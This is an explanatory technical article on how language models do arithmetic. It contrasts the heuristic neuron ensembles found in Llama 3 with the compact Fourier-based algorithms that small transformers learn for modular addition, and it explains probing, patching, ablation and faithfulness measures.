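# Heuristic Ensembles and Compact Algorithms in Language Models

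## What it means to find a heuristic or an algorithm inside a transformer

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and scores every token (a word, part of a word or a number) that could come next. Training adjusts billions of numerical parameters until those scores fit real text. Nobody specifies how the trained model computes the scores, and the field of mechanistic interpretability tries to recover that method from the network's parameters and internal activity. Tasks with a definite right answer, such as adding two numbers or finding the legal moves in a board game, are convenient test cases because researchers know what a correct method would look like. They want to know whether the model follows one short, general procedure or combines many narrow rules, each unreliable by itself, into an answer that is usually right.

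Interpretability researchers initially hoped to find procedures inside networks. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the neurons of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, and reported finding orderly structure where they had expected a mess. Their main example was a family of neurons that respond to curves at different angles. They worked out from the weights how simpler line and curve detectors feed these neurons, then set the weights of a replacement by hand, and the replacement behaved much like the original. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) extended this work to transformers, the type of network behind language models, and compared it to turning a compiled binary back into readable source code. The comparison is imperfect because ordinary software begins as source code, whereas training goes straight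 from an objective to parameters, as the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* points out. A trained network therefore may not contain a readable program to recover.

The first results on transformers already included both simple heuristics and something closer to an algorithm. Elhage and colleagues showed that a transformer with a single attention layer amounts to an ensemble of simple statistical rules. Some rules raise the score of a token based on the one just before it, and others raise the score of token C when the current token is B and A appeared earlier. Models with two such layers also developed "induction heads", which work more like a procedure and continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence. All of these models lacked the MLP layers that ordinary transformers have. The team called this a major weakness, and it matters here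 because the narrow rules that researchers later found in arithmetic are mostly in MLP neurons.

### From a prompt to next-token scores

A transformer first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. That vector is the start of the residual stream at the token's position. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the original token vector and all earlier outputs, and a later layer can cancel one of these terms only by adding its negative.

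Each layer has two parts, one of which is a set of attention heads that move information between positions. For a given position, a head computes how much weight to put on each position up to that point, takes a weighted sum of what it extracts from them, and adds the result to the stream. In the prompt "226 − 68 =", for example, the model has to produce its answer at the equals sign, but the operands are at other positions, so attention heads have to bring them over. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2025) found that a handful of heads do this in Llama 3 8B, each copying from one position to the final position. Llama 3 8B is a small open model from 2024 that has a single token for each whole number up to about 1,000.

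The MLP, or feed-forward layer, works on each position separately. Leaving out constant terms, its output is

MLP(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ, where aᵢ = g(x · kᵢ)

Here x is the residual stream at that position (rescaled), kᵢ holds the input weights of neuron i, and g is a simple non-linear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The result aᵢ is the neuron's activation, a single number that changes with the prompt. Training fixes the output vector vᵢ, so it is the same for every prompt. Models differ in how they compute the activation, but they all use the weighted sum, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same equation.

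Each neuron in the equation can be read as a pattern that makes it fire, paired with a response that it adds when it does. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) tested this reading in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, using a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled 160 of its 65,536 neurons, collected the 25 training passages that activated each one most strongly, and asked graduate students in language processing to look for recurring patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and the patterns covered 65 to 80 percent of the passages. One neuron fired on text ending in "substitutes", and another on text about television shows.

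The evidence is thinner for the response half of the pair. Geva and colleagues converted each output vector into a ranking of the vocabulary and checked whether its top token matched the real next word in the neuron's strongest passage. The two almost never matched in the lower ten layers. In the upper layers the match rate rose to 3.5 percent, far above the 0.0004 percent expected by chance, but most neurons still failed the test. Each layer also combined the outputs of many neurons. A typical passage activated 10 to 50 percent of a layer's 4,096 neurons, and in at least about 68 percent of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any single neuron in it. Another reason to be careful with neat labels is that the strongest 25 passages are weak evidence of what a neuron does at lower activations. Some neurons respond to several unrelated things; Olah and colleagues found one in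 their vision network that fired for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

After the last layer, the model computes each token's logit as the dot product of the final residual stream with that token's vector u. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. Since the stream is a sum, each logit is a sum too, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows how to split it into one direct contribution from every head and every neuron. Neuron i adds aᵢ(vᵢ · u) to the logit of the token with vector u, apart from a rescaling of the whole stream.

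This additivity lets weak rules combine to produce a precise answer. For "226 − 68 =", Nikankin and colleagues show one neuron that favours results between 150 and 180 and another that favours results ending in 8. Together they favour 158, 168 and 178 over other results, and other neurons have to separate those three. However, the split covers only direct contributions. A neuron in an early layer may add nothing directly to the right logit and still matter a great deal through its effect on later layers.

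### Probes, patching, ablation and faithfulness

To test whether some quantity is present inside a model, a researcher can record the model's internal activity on many inputs and train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the quantity from that activity. Nikankin and colleagues trained a probe at every layer and position of Llama 3 8B to predict the answer to an arithmetic prompt. The probes were highly accurate only at the final position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards, which narrowed the search for the neurons that produce the answer.

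*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) collects reasons why probe results are easy to over-interpret. A flexible probe can learn the task by itself, so Hewitt and Liang proposed also training it on randomised labels, which it can fit only by memorising. Linear probes tended to do much better on the real labels than on the random ones, while more complex probes showed a smaller gap. Probes can also recover a surprising amount of information from networks with random weights. The most damaging result for causal claims comes from Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who built training data in which a property was the same in every example, and therefore useless for the model's own task, and found that probes could still learn to predict it. A probe shows that information is present in the model's activity, but not that the model uses it. If a probe recovers the carry digit in an addition, the model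 may be doing column addition, but the result is equally compatible with the digit being a by-product that no later computation depends on.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses a component's activity by replacing it. The experimenter runs the model on "21 + 17 =" and stores the activity of one component, then runs it on "226 − 68 =" with the stored activity in place of the component's own. If probability moves away from 158 and towards 38, the answer depends on something the component carries. Later layers recompute from the patched activity, and the measured effect includes their changes, so patching alone can't distinguish a component that writes the answer from one that supplies an input to a later step. If the first prompt had also been a subtraction, a component that only distinguishes plus from minus would have had nearly the same activity in both runs, and the swap would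 not have revealed its role.

Ablation is a cruder method than patching. The experimenter switches a component off and checks what the model can no longer do. The simplest way is to set the component's activity to zero, but Ferrando and colleagues warn that this can push the network into states that never occur in normal running. The damage may then be due more to the unusual state than to the missing component. Replacing the activity with its average over many prompts is less disruptive, since it removes only what varies from prompt to prompt. If accuracy falls, the model depended on the component, but it may have done so even if accuracy holds up, because later components sometimes compensate for the loss, which is known as self-repair. In a system of many overlapping rules, removing any one of them may also have little effect on accuracy.

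Researchers use these interventions to pick out a circuit, the subset of components that they believe carries out the task, and then ask how much of the model's behaviour survives when only the circuit is left working. That is its faithfulness:

F(c) = (score of circuit c − score with everything ablated) / (score of full model − score with everything ablated)

Subtracting the fully ablated model's score from both the circuit's score and the full model's score excludes performance that remains after full ablation. If the full model scores 1.0, the fully ablated model 0.2 and the circuit 0.9, faithfulness is (0.9 - 0.2) / (1.0 - 0.2), or 0.875.

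The arithmetic circuit that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B scored 0.96 on average across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They calculated the score by dividing the logit of the correct answer by the highest logit of any token, so 0.96 does not mean that the circuit got 96 percent of the answers right. An average below 1 implies that another token had a higher logit than the correct answer on at least some prompts. They also tested the circuit only on prompts that the full model answers correctly, so the score does not cover the model's mistakes. Other choices of score or ablation can give different values. Even a perfect score would not show how the circuit produces its answers, since a component that stored every answer separately could score as well as one that calculated them.

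### Heuristic, ensemble, algorithm, lookup

A lookup table stores each problem with its answer and cannot answer a problem it does not contain. For addition of whole numbers with a sum of at most 1,000, the table would have about half a million entries. The philosopher Ned Block described the extreme version, now called Blockhead, a machine that appears intelligent because it holds an enormous table of inputs and replies.

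A compact algorithm has a short description and gives the right answer over its whole domain. In column addition, for example, you add the rightmost digits, write down the last digit of the result, carry the rest, and repeat one column to the left. This procedure needs the sums of single digits and a rule for carrying, and it works for numbers of any length.

A heuristic is a simple rule that favours certain answers on part of the input range but is not correct across all of it. For example, the rule "if the result lies between 150 and 180, raise the scores of all numbers in that range" applies to thousands of problems but does not determine the answer to any of them by itself. A heuristic ensemble, also called a "bag of heuristics", is a large set of such rules whose contributions add up to the model's answer. Nikankin and colleagues use the latter term for what they found in arithmetic,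 and contrast it with both robust algorithms and memorisation.

These are working definitions, and whether they mark real divisions is disputed, partly because a heuristic that applies to only one problem is an entry in a lookup table. Nikankin and colleagues themselves speak of "memorized rules". One model may also use several mechanisms. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, place them in a hierarchy, with verbatim recall and shallow correlations low down and compact circuits at the top, and argue that researchers should ask which mechanism handles a given task in a given model. The mix can change during training. They cite small networks that first memorise their examples and then, late in training, start to generalise while their internal complexity falls.

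The difference matters for predicting a model's behaviour without trying every input. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal 2022 note by Olah, points out that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their size, so nobody can understand a network by going through them all. Programmers avoid this problem because code describes a program's behaviour on all inputs in a manageable space. If a model really performs column addition, a few lines of code can describe what it does and predict its answers to untested sums. An ensemble of heuristics may have no description that is as short or as predictive. An explanation would have to list the rules and their strengths, and whether the model gets a new sum right depends on how those rules happen to overlap on that sum.

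Olah expected the work to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program, and he did not promise short explanations. A complete description can be finite and still be far too long to read. An ensemble, however, does not have to take long to describe. If fifty neurons each favour a range of thirty numbers and the ranges are evenly spaced, one sentence can describe all fifty. The length of the explanation then depends on how many corrections that sentence needs.

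## Heuristic neurons that answer arithmetic prompts

The evidence that language models do arithmetic with a heuristic ensemble comes mainly from Nikankin and colleagues, who studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J without further training on arithmetic. Every prompt had four tokens (a number, an operator, a second number and an equals sign), and the model had to give the answer as its next token. In most experiments the two numbers ran from 0 to 300. Division dropped the remainder, so the right answer to "45 ÷ 4 =" was 11.

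The four models differ greatly in how well they do this:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Llama 3 8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

Pythia and GPT-J are worse at division than their scores suggest, because half of the division prompts have the answer 0. Nikankin and colleagues searched for circuits using only prompts that the model answered correctly, which excludes most sums for these two models. The results below are for Llama 3 8B unless another model is named.

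### Narrowing the search to 200 neurons per layer

To find the circuit, Nikankin and colleagues patched one attention head or MLP layer at a time, using activity from a prompt with a different answer. They scored each swap by the relative change in two probabilities:

E = ½ [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ]

Here r is the right answer, r′ is the answer to the other prompt, and P and P\* are the probabilities before and after the swap. Suppose a swap raises the probability of r′ from 0.01 to 0.03 and lowers the probability of r from 0.8 to 0.4. The two terms are 2 and 1, and E is 1.5.

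The MLP layers mattered more than the attention heads. Three of the copying heads serve all four operations: one copies the first number, one the operator and one the second number. Six heads were enough for a faithful circuit in addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20. Neurons in the first MLP layer respond to properties of single numbers, so the information copied to the equals sign already includes some useful features. For example, one neuron fires for numbers near 17 or 170, and another for numbers above 100.

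Nikankin and colleagues then patched individual neurons from layer 16 onwards, where they could read off the answer with probes. Most neurons had almost no effect. Faithfulness was still high when they kept only the 200 neurons with the largest effects in each layer, about 1.5 percent, and held the rest at their average activity. Over 16 layers, that makes 3,200 neurons for each operation. The sets for different operations overlap considerably. About 54 percent of the neurons in two sets combined are common to both, so roughly 70 percent of one operation's neurons also belong to the other's.

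The claim that these neurons are enough depends on the faithfulness score, which is based on a ratio of logits that can change without any change in the model's behaviour. If the logits for 158 and 168 are 19 and 20, the ratio is 0.95. Adding 80 to every logit would raise the ratio to 0.99 without changing any of the probabilities.

The evidence that the model needs such neurons is firmer. In *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy directly. When they zeroed the 320 neurons with the largest patching effects in the later layers of Llama 3 8B, accuracy on addition fell from 92.0 to 0.3 percent. Zeroing 320 randomly chosen neurons left it at 92.1 percent.

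### Five types of rule

Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation against the two numbers in the prompt, which gives a square map of when the neuron fires. Many of the maps showed regular stripes, bands or grids. From these they drew up five types of heuristic:

| Type | When the neuron fires | Example |
|--|--|--|
| Range | A number or the result lies in an interval | The sum is between 240 and 270 |
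| Modulo | A number or the result leaves a given remainder | The product is divisible by 13 |
| Digit pattern | Some digits of a number or the result match a template | The second number ends in 8 |
| Identical operands | Both numbers are equal | In subtraction, a neuron that favours 0 |
| Multi-result | The result is one of two to four unrelated values (division only) | The quotient is 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

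The paper also distinguishes direct from indirect heuristics. A direct heuristic depends on both numbers, and its output vector raises the logits of matching answers. An indirect heuristic depends on only one of the numbers, so it cannot favour the right answer by itself, and later layers often use its output.

The prompt "226 − 68 =" activates both direct and indirect neurons. One indirect neuron fires when the second number is 5 to 25 above a multiple of 50, and 68 is 18 above 50. Of the two direct neurons, one is for results between 150 and 180 and the other is for results ending in 8. Together, these two don't distinguish the correct answer, 158, from 168 or 178.

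A third rule, from the modulo family, could break the tie. Dividing by 3 leaves a remainder of 2 for 158, 0 for 168 and 1 for 178. Suppose, for illustration, that a neuron favours results with a remainder of 2, and that each of the three direct neurons adds exactly 2 to the logits it favours:

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 after division by 3 | Total |
|--|--|--|--|--|
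| 158 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 168 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 178 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 155 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 248 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

A lead of 2 in the logits makes 158 about 7.4 times as probable as each competing answer. No neuron in this example computes 226 − 68 by itself, but a direct neuron can only fire on the right prompts if its input already contains information about the difference between the two numbers. Identifying the neuron's rule does not explain how earlier layers produced that information.

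### How a neuron gets its label

Nikankin and colleagues had 3,200 neurons to label for each operation, so they automated the labelling. For each neuron and rule, their program lists the k prompts to which the rule applies and the k prompts on which the neuron is strongest, then calculates the share of prompts that appear on both lists. The neuron gets the rule's label if this share is at least 0.6, and it can have several labels. For direct heuristics, a neuron's strength on a prompt is its activation multiplied by the logit that its output vector gives to the correct answer.

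For example, the rule "the sum is between 150 and 180" covers 5,146 of the 90,601 addition prompts in which both numbers run from 0 to 300. The program therefore takes the neuron's top 5,146 prompts and requires at least 60 percent of them, or 3,088, to have a sum in that range. A neuron unrelated to the rule would match on about 6 percent, so 60 percent is strong evidence of a connection.

The same threshold is a much weaker test for broad rules. Half of all prompts have an even first number, so a neuron unrelated to evenness would still score about 0.5. Each neuron also has many chances to match a rule, since the modulo family alone has 83 combinations of divisor and remainder, which can apply to either number or to the result. Nobody knows the true labels, so Nikankin and colleagues chose 0.6 after estimating by hand how many false and missed matches different thresholds produced.

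This procedure gave at least one label to 91 percent of the 3,200 neurons for each operation. The researchers could not recognise a pattern in the maps of the others. Even a label that fits is only approximate. For example, one subtraction neuron is labelled "result divisible by 8", but the ten numbers it favours most are all divisible by 16. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that the types reflect patterns that people find easy to see, which may not be the ones the model uses.

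The number of neurons that get a label also depends on the list of rules. Du and colleagues applied the same 0.6 threshold to their 320 addition neurons, but used only the digits of the result as categories ("ends in 6", "has 3 in the tens place"). Only 66 neurons matched any category. This is compatible with the 91 percent, because they left out ranges, remainders other than the last digit, and all rules about the two input numbers.

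They then trained a simple linear classifier on the activity of all 320 neurons together, and it identified each digit of the sum with over 90 percent accuracy. The matching procedure misses some of this information because it looks only at the prompts that activate each neuron most strongly. Some neurons have a distinct level of activation for a particular digit without reaching their maximum there.

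### Switching rules off and rewriting digits

Labels based on activation patterns could describe neurons correctly and still be irrelevant to the answer. Nikankin and colleagues tested this with two knockout experiments. In one, they took each heuristic in turn, set all neurons with that label to zero and measured accuracy on two groups of 100 prompts. The rule applied to every prompt in one group and to none in the other. The model had answered all of these prompts correctly beforehand. Averaged over heuristics, accuracy after the knockout was as follows:

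| Operation | Prompts covered by the rule | Other prompts |
|--|--|--|
| Addition | 56% | 86% |
| Subtraction | 64% | 88% |
| Multiplication | 80% | 89% |
| Division | 78% | 91% |

The damage is greater on prompts covered by the neurons' labelled rule, most clearly in addition and subtraction. In multiplication, the gap between covered and other prompts is only 9 points. Accuracy also falls on prompts outside the rule, so many of these neurons do more than their label describes. The model still gets more than half of the covered prompts right, as one would expect from an ensemble in which other rules still support the correct answer. Nikankin and colleagues also found that some neurons do not fire on every prompt their rule covers.

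The other experiment starts from a single prompt. For "226 − 68 =", for example, it finds every heuristic that applies to 226, 68 or the answer, 158, and switches off the neurons that best fit those heuristics. In both Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, this reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose labels did not apply. The labels can therefore be used to identify the neurons that a particular calculation depends on. This is the study's best evidence for the heuristic ensemble, because labels that were random or unrelated to what the neurons do would not have produced this difference.

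Du and colleagues tried to change a model's answer to a chosen number, which is harder than making the answer wrong. To turn the 136 in "120 + 16 =" into 137, they zeroed the 50 neurons most important for answers ending in 6. They then set the 50 most important for answers ending in 7 to their average activity on sums that end in 7. These edits produced the intended last digit in 81.4 percent of cases and the intended tens digit in 68.1 percent. Edits to the hundreds digit succeeded in 39.0 percent of cases, even with 100 neurons. In the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, edits to the last digit worked about half the time.

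Success depended heavily on the digits involved. Changing a final 0 to a 2 worked in 95.2 percent of cases and changing it to a 9 in 93.4 percent, but changing it to a 5 worked in only 37.4 percent. This pattern fits digits arranged in a circle, with 9 next to 0. If the neurons were instead a collection of unrelated rules, one for each digit, 2 and 9 would not obviously be easier to reach from 0 than 5 is.

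Other researchers have found that such neurons are more organized than the word "bag" suggests. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) sort 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B into groups by the period of the Fourier feature each group computes. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) proposes a different grouping, in which separate sets of MLP neurons produce each digit of the result in parallel. Both groupings are compatible with the knockout results, which show that the labelled neurons matter for particular sums but not that the five types are the best way to describe them.

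### Wrong answers and the order of learning

Most of these experiments use only sums that the model gets right, but Nikankin and colleagues also compared 50 correct answers with 50 wrong ones. The prompts that the model got wrong had more associated heuristic neurons on average, which suggests that the mistakes don't happen because too few heuristics apply. However, the total contribution of all the heuristic neurons to the correct answer's logit was slightly lower on these prompts, and the researchers concluded that errors come mainly from weak support for the correct answer.

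That explanation is incomplete. A model makes a mistake when another number has a higher logit than the correct one, and the analysis did not measure support for that other number. A prompt to which many rules apply may also have many rules that favour a near miss. The difference in total support was small and came from 100 prompts, so it isn't yet enough to predict which sums the model will get wrong.

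Nikankin and colleagues also tested whether the ensemble was a leftover from early training or a late replacement for some other method. They used Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published checkpoints, copies of the model saved throughout training. They followed it from step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint that met their standard for good arithmetic performance, to the last one at step 143,000. The finished model's heuristic neurons appeared gradually over this period. At each checkpoint, neurons that would remain in the final ensemble accounted for 79 percent of the heuristics' contribution on average. Switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint.

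On their project page, Nikankin and colleagues say this makes another, algorithm-based mechanism unlikely. The evidence counts against a hidden second method that could take over when the heuristics fail, at least for the sums they tested. It is weaker evidence of how models learn arithmetic, because the finished Pythia-6.9B gets only 30 percent of additions and 4 percent of subtractions right. A model that reaches 97 percent may go through a change during training that Pythia never did. The study also does not cover the first 23,000 training steps.

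### The same operation in another form

All of these experiments kept each number in a single token, with answers below 1,000. Column addition works on separate digits, but a model that receives 226 as one token doesn't start with separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues note that models which read numbers digit by digit might work differently, and Du and colleagues state the same limitation for their own work. The way Llama 3 receives numbers may therefore partly explain why it doesn't use column addition.

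The workshop paper *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (Sun, Sun and Shepard, 2024) gave an early sign that a model's method can change with the form of the task. Sun and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google, additions of two numbers with one to eight digits each. They sorted the additions into 64 classes by the lengths of the two numbers and used activation patching to measure how much each attention head mattered in each class. The important heads fell into three broad groups: one for numbers of equal length, one for sums with a single-digit number and one for everything else. A model with a single general procedure should rely on much the same heads in every class. Sun and colleagues call a sharp change in the important heads between classes an algorithmic phase transition.

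Sun and colleagues' evidence is preliminary. They compared only attention heads because they assumed that MLPs mainly retrieve facts, but Nikankin and colleagues found that MLPs do most of the computation in arithmetic. Heads move information between positions, so changing the length of the numbers could change which heads matter even if the calculation stayed the same. Sun and colleagues also did not determine which method the model uses in any of the groups.

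Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, kept the numbers short and wrote the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. They gave them to three Llama 3 models with one, three and eight billion parameters. Accuracy varied widely with the form. The largest model solved 96.9 percent of 2,520 multiplications in code, 75.4 percent in symbols and 65.3 percent in word problems. The smallest solved 73.3, 21.0 and 48.2 percent, respectively.

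Naganna and colleagues looked for important neurons separately in each form, again using only correctly answered prompts. They first used gradients to get a fast, approximate estimate of every neuron's effect, then patched the top 2,000 candidates in each layer one by one. The three resulting lists shared the largest proportion of their neurons when each contained about 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Longer lists shared a smaller proportion, which suggests that the three forms use a common core of neurons, along with others more specific to one form.

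The researchers then kept only the shared neurons working in the later MLP layers and replaced the others with their average activations, leaving attention heads and earlier layers intact. Faithfulness, again measured as a logit ratio, came close to that of the full model for addition and subtraction with about 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Multiplication and division needed more. Removing the shared neurons quickly destroyed performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

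It is less clear whether a shared neuron follows the same rule in each form. Naganna and colleagues applied the labelling procedure with its 0.6 threshold and grouped the labels into families, such as "result range" or "operand pattern". In the largest model, 53.9 percent of the labelled addition neurons had exactly the same families in all three forms. The figure was between 20 and 25 percent for each of the other operations, and the average over all four was 30.6 percent. These figures are above chance, which is about 5 percent for addition and less for the others, but the agreement is mostly partial, with a neuron keeping some families and gaining or losing others. Many shared neurons had no label, including 344 of the 768 for division.

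In their most striking experiment, they tried to correct the model's wrong answers. They picked calculations that the model solves in one form but not another, then copied the shared neurons' activity at the final position from the successful run into the failed one. For addition and subtraction, copying about 50 neurons per layer into symbolic prompts from either code or word problems corrected more than 97 percent of the failures. The rate was 80 to 85 percent for multiplication. For division, it was about 90 percent from word problems but varied more from code, where copying more neurons lowered the rate. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none of the failures.

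Naganna and colleagues conclude that most of these failures come from the wrong activity in a shared circuit, not from a different circuit. The transfers show that activity from one form can produce the right answer in another, but not where the failed run went wrong. If the model misread a word problem or brought the wrong number to the final position, the later neurons would receive bad input, and overwriting their activity would fix the answer without correcting the earlier error. The copied activity may also contain the answer, since these neurons raise its logit directly. Copying activity from a calculation with different numbers would help check this, because the model should then give that calculation's answer. Naganna and colleagues describe such a control in their methods, but their results section discusses only matching calculations and random neurons.

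## Compact algorithms in small transformers trained on modular addition

The best evidence that a transformer can learn a compact algorithm comes from networks that researchers trained from scratch on one task, modular addition. These networks are far smaller than Llama 3 8B. To add two numbers modulo p, you add them as usual, divide by p and keep the remainder. On a clock, p is 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 13 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 1. Both inputs run from 0 to p − 1, so there are only p² problems, and researchers can test a network on all of them.

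In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small transformer does modular addition. They trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to add modulo p = 113. It trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible problems and eventually solved nearly all of the rest.

### Numbers as angles

The network places each number on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a gets the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p, and the network stores this angle as the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa). The frequency is the number of times the sequence from 0 to p − 1 goes round the circle. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two inputs into the angle of their sum:

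cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

No separate step is needed to divide by p, because a full turn leads back to the same angle. Finally, the output weights score every candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

This score is 1 if c is the right answer and at most 1 for any other candidate. The logit of c is a weighted sum of these scores, one for each of a few frequencies.

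Take 10 + 3 on the clock. At frequency 1, each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 sits at 300 degrees (cosine 0.5, sine −0.87) and 3 at 90 degrees (cosine 0, sine 1). The products give a cosine of 0.87 and a sine of 0.5 for the sum, which is the angle of 30 degrees, where 1 sits. However, candidates 0 and 2 are right beside it and score 0.87, so the lead is small. Adding frequencies 3 and 5 makes it much larger:

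| Candidate | Frequency 1 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 5 | Total |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.87 | 0 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

The remaining candidates mirror these, with 0 scoring the same as 2, 11 the same as 3, and so on. Frequency 3 by itself gives the maximum score to 1, 5 and 9, the numbers that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, so it works like one of the modulo heuristics in Llama 3 8B. Unlike those heuristics, the frequencies all follow a single formula, which fixes how much each one adds to every candidate's score.

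Nanda and colleagues' network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. To test their account, they replaced parts of the network with formulas. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple expression in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained over 85 percent of the variance in activation. Replacing those neurons with the expressions left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss, which training minimises, by 3 percent. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores explained 95 percent of the variance in the logits, and using it in place of the logits lowered the loss on unseen problems. Removing the ten directions of MLP activity that carry the five angles raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among 113 answers.

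This is a harder test than the faithfulness scores for arithmetic circuits, because the formulas replaced the components and the network still worked.

### How the algorithm replaces memorised answers

The network develops this method during training. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found that small networks can go from chance-level to perfect performance on unseen problems long after fitting their training examples, and called this late improvement "grokking". Nanda and colleagues' network quickly reached 100 percent accuracy on its training problems but needed around 10,000 passes through them before it solved unseen ones.

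To see what happened in between, they measured two things throughout training. One was how much the network's loss on training problems rose when they deleted the five key frequencies from its logits, which should hurt the rotation method far more than memorised answers. The other was the loss when they kept only those frequencies. The two measures divide training into three phases:

- Up to about pass 1,400, the network memorises its training problems and makes no use of the key frequencies.
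- From 1,400 to 9,400, deleting the key frequencies does more and more damage. The network is switching to the rotation method, although its ordinary losses barely move.
- From 9,400 to 14,000, the memorised answers disappear and performance on unseen problems jumps.

The algorithm is therefore in place well before the sudden improvement. Nanda and colleagues attribute the switch from memorisation to the rotation method to weight decay, a part of the training procedure that keeps shrinking the parameters. The rotation method needs smaller parameters than memorisation does, so weight decay favours it. Their networks never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, and the delay disappeared when they had enough training data. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) treats the process in the same way, and hypothesises that only two families of circuits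 matter for the loss in modular addition, one that memorises and one that generalises. Nikankin and colleagues saw no such replacement of one mechanism by another in the Pythia-6.9B checkpoints they examined.

It is less clear why training settles on circles. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified network in which each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies. They proved that the frequency with the largest initial size and the best-aligned phases grows much faster than the others until it dominates the neuron. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that earlier work has not fully explained why training finds Fourier features, because showing that they can represent modular addition does not show that training must find them. Fourier features also appear in quite different networks, including an image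 generator that adds numbers shown as pictures (*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, 2026).

### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two similar transformers on addition modulo 59 and found that they solved it in different ways. They concluded that the one with ordinary attention used the method above, which they call the Clock. In the other, they fixed the attention weights to be the same for every input, which removes an easy way to multiply the two inputs. That network used a procedure they call the Pizza.

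The Pizza method takes the average of the two points on the circle. For 10 and 3 on the clock, the midpoint lies in the direction of 15 degrees, at 0.26 of the distance from the centre to the rim. Doubling the angle gives 30 degrees, the position of 1. The distance from the centre depends on how far apart the inputs are, and it scales the score:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

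If the inputs are opposite each other, such as 9 and 3, their midpoint is the centre of the circle and has no direction. The Pizza method then can't tell the candidates apart at that frequency. With a prime p, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still get weak scores.

Zhong and colleagues showed this weakness by deleting all but one circle from the networks' number embeddings. The network with fixed attention then solved only 32.8 percent of problems and failed completely at certain differences between a and b. With three circles, it solved 91.4 percent of problems and the network with ordinary attention solved all of them. The Pizza procedure is thus an ensemble of flawed copies of one method, each running at a different frequency and covering problems on which another is weak. It is still compact because the copies differ only in frequency.

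Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that there are two methods. In both of Zhong and colleagues' trained networks, they looked at the inputs to all neurons that share a frequency. More than 99 percent of the variation lay in two dimensions and formed a filled disc, as averaging predicts, whereas the Clock method would give only a circle. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. However, their evidence concerns the MLP's inputs, and the two networks may still differ in its outputs. Zhong and colleagues' finding that only one of the networks fails at certain distances still needs an explanation.

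### Hundreds of neurons as one integral

Neither account explained how the MLP turns its inputs into the angle of the sum. Zhong and colleagues had run the MLP on every input and confirmed that it doubles the angle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) derived the doubling from the network's parameters in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. They studied transformers with fixed attention, p = 59 and 512 neurons, and their main model used four frequencies.

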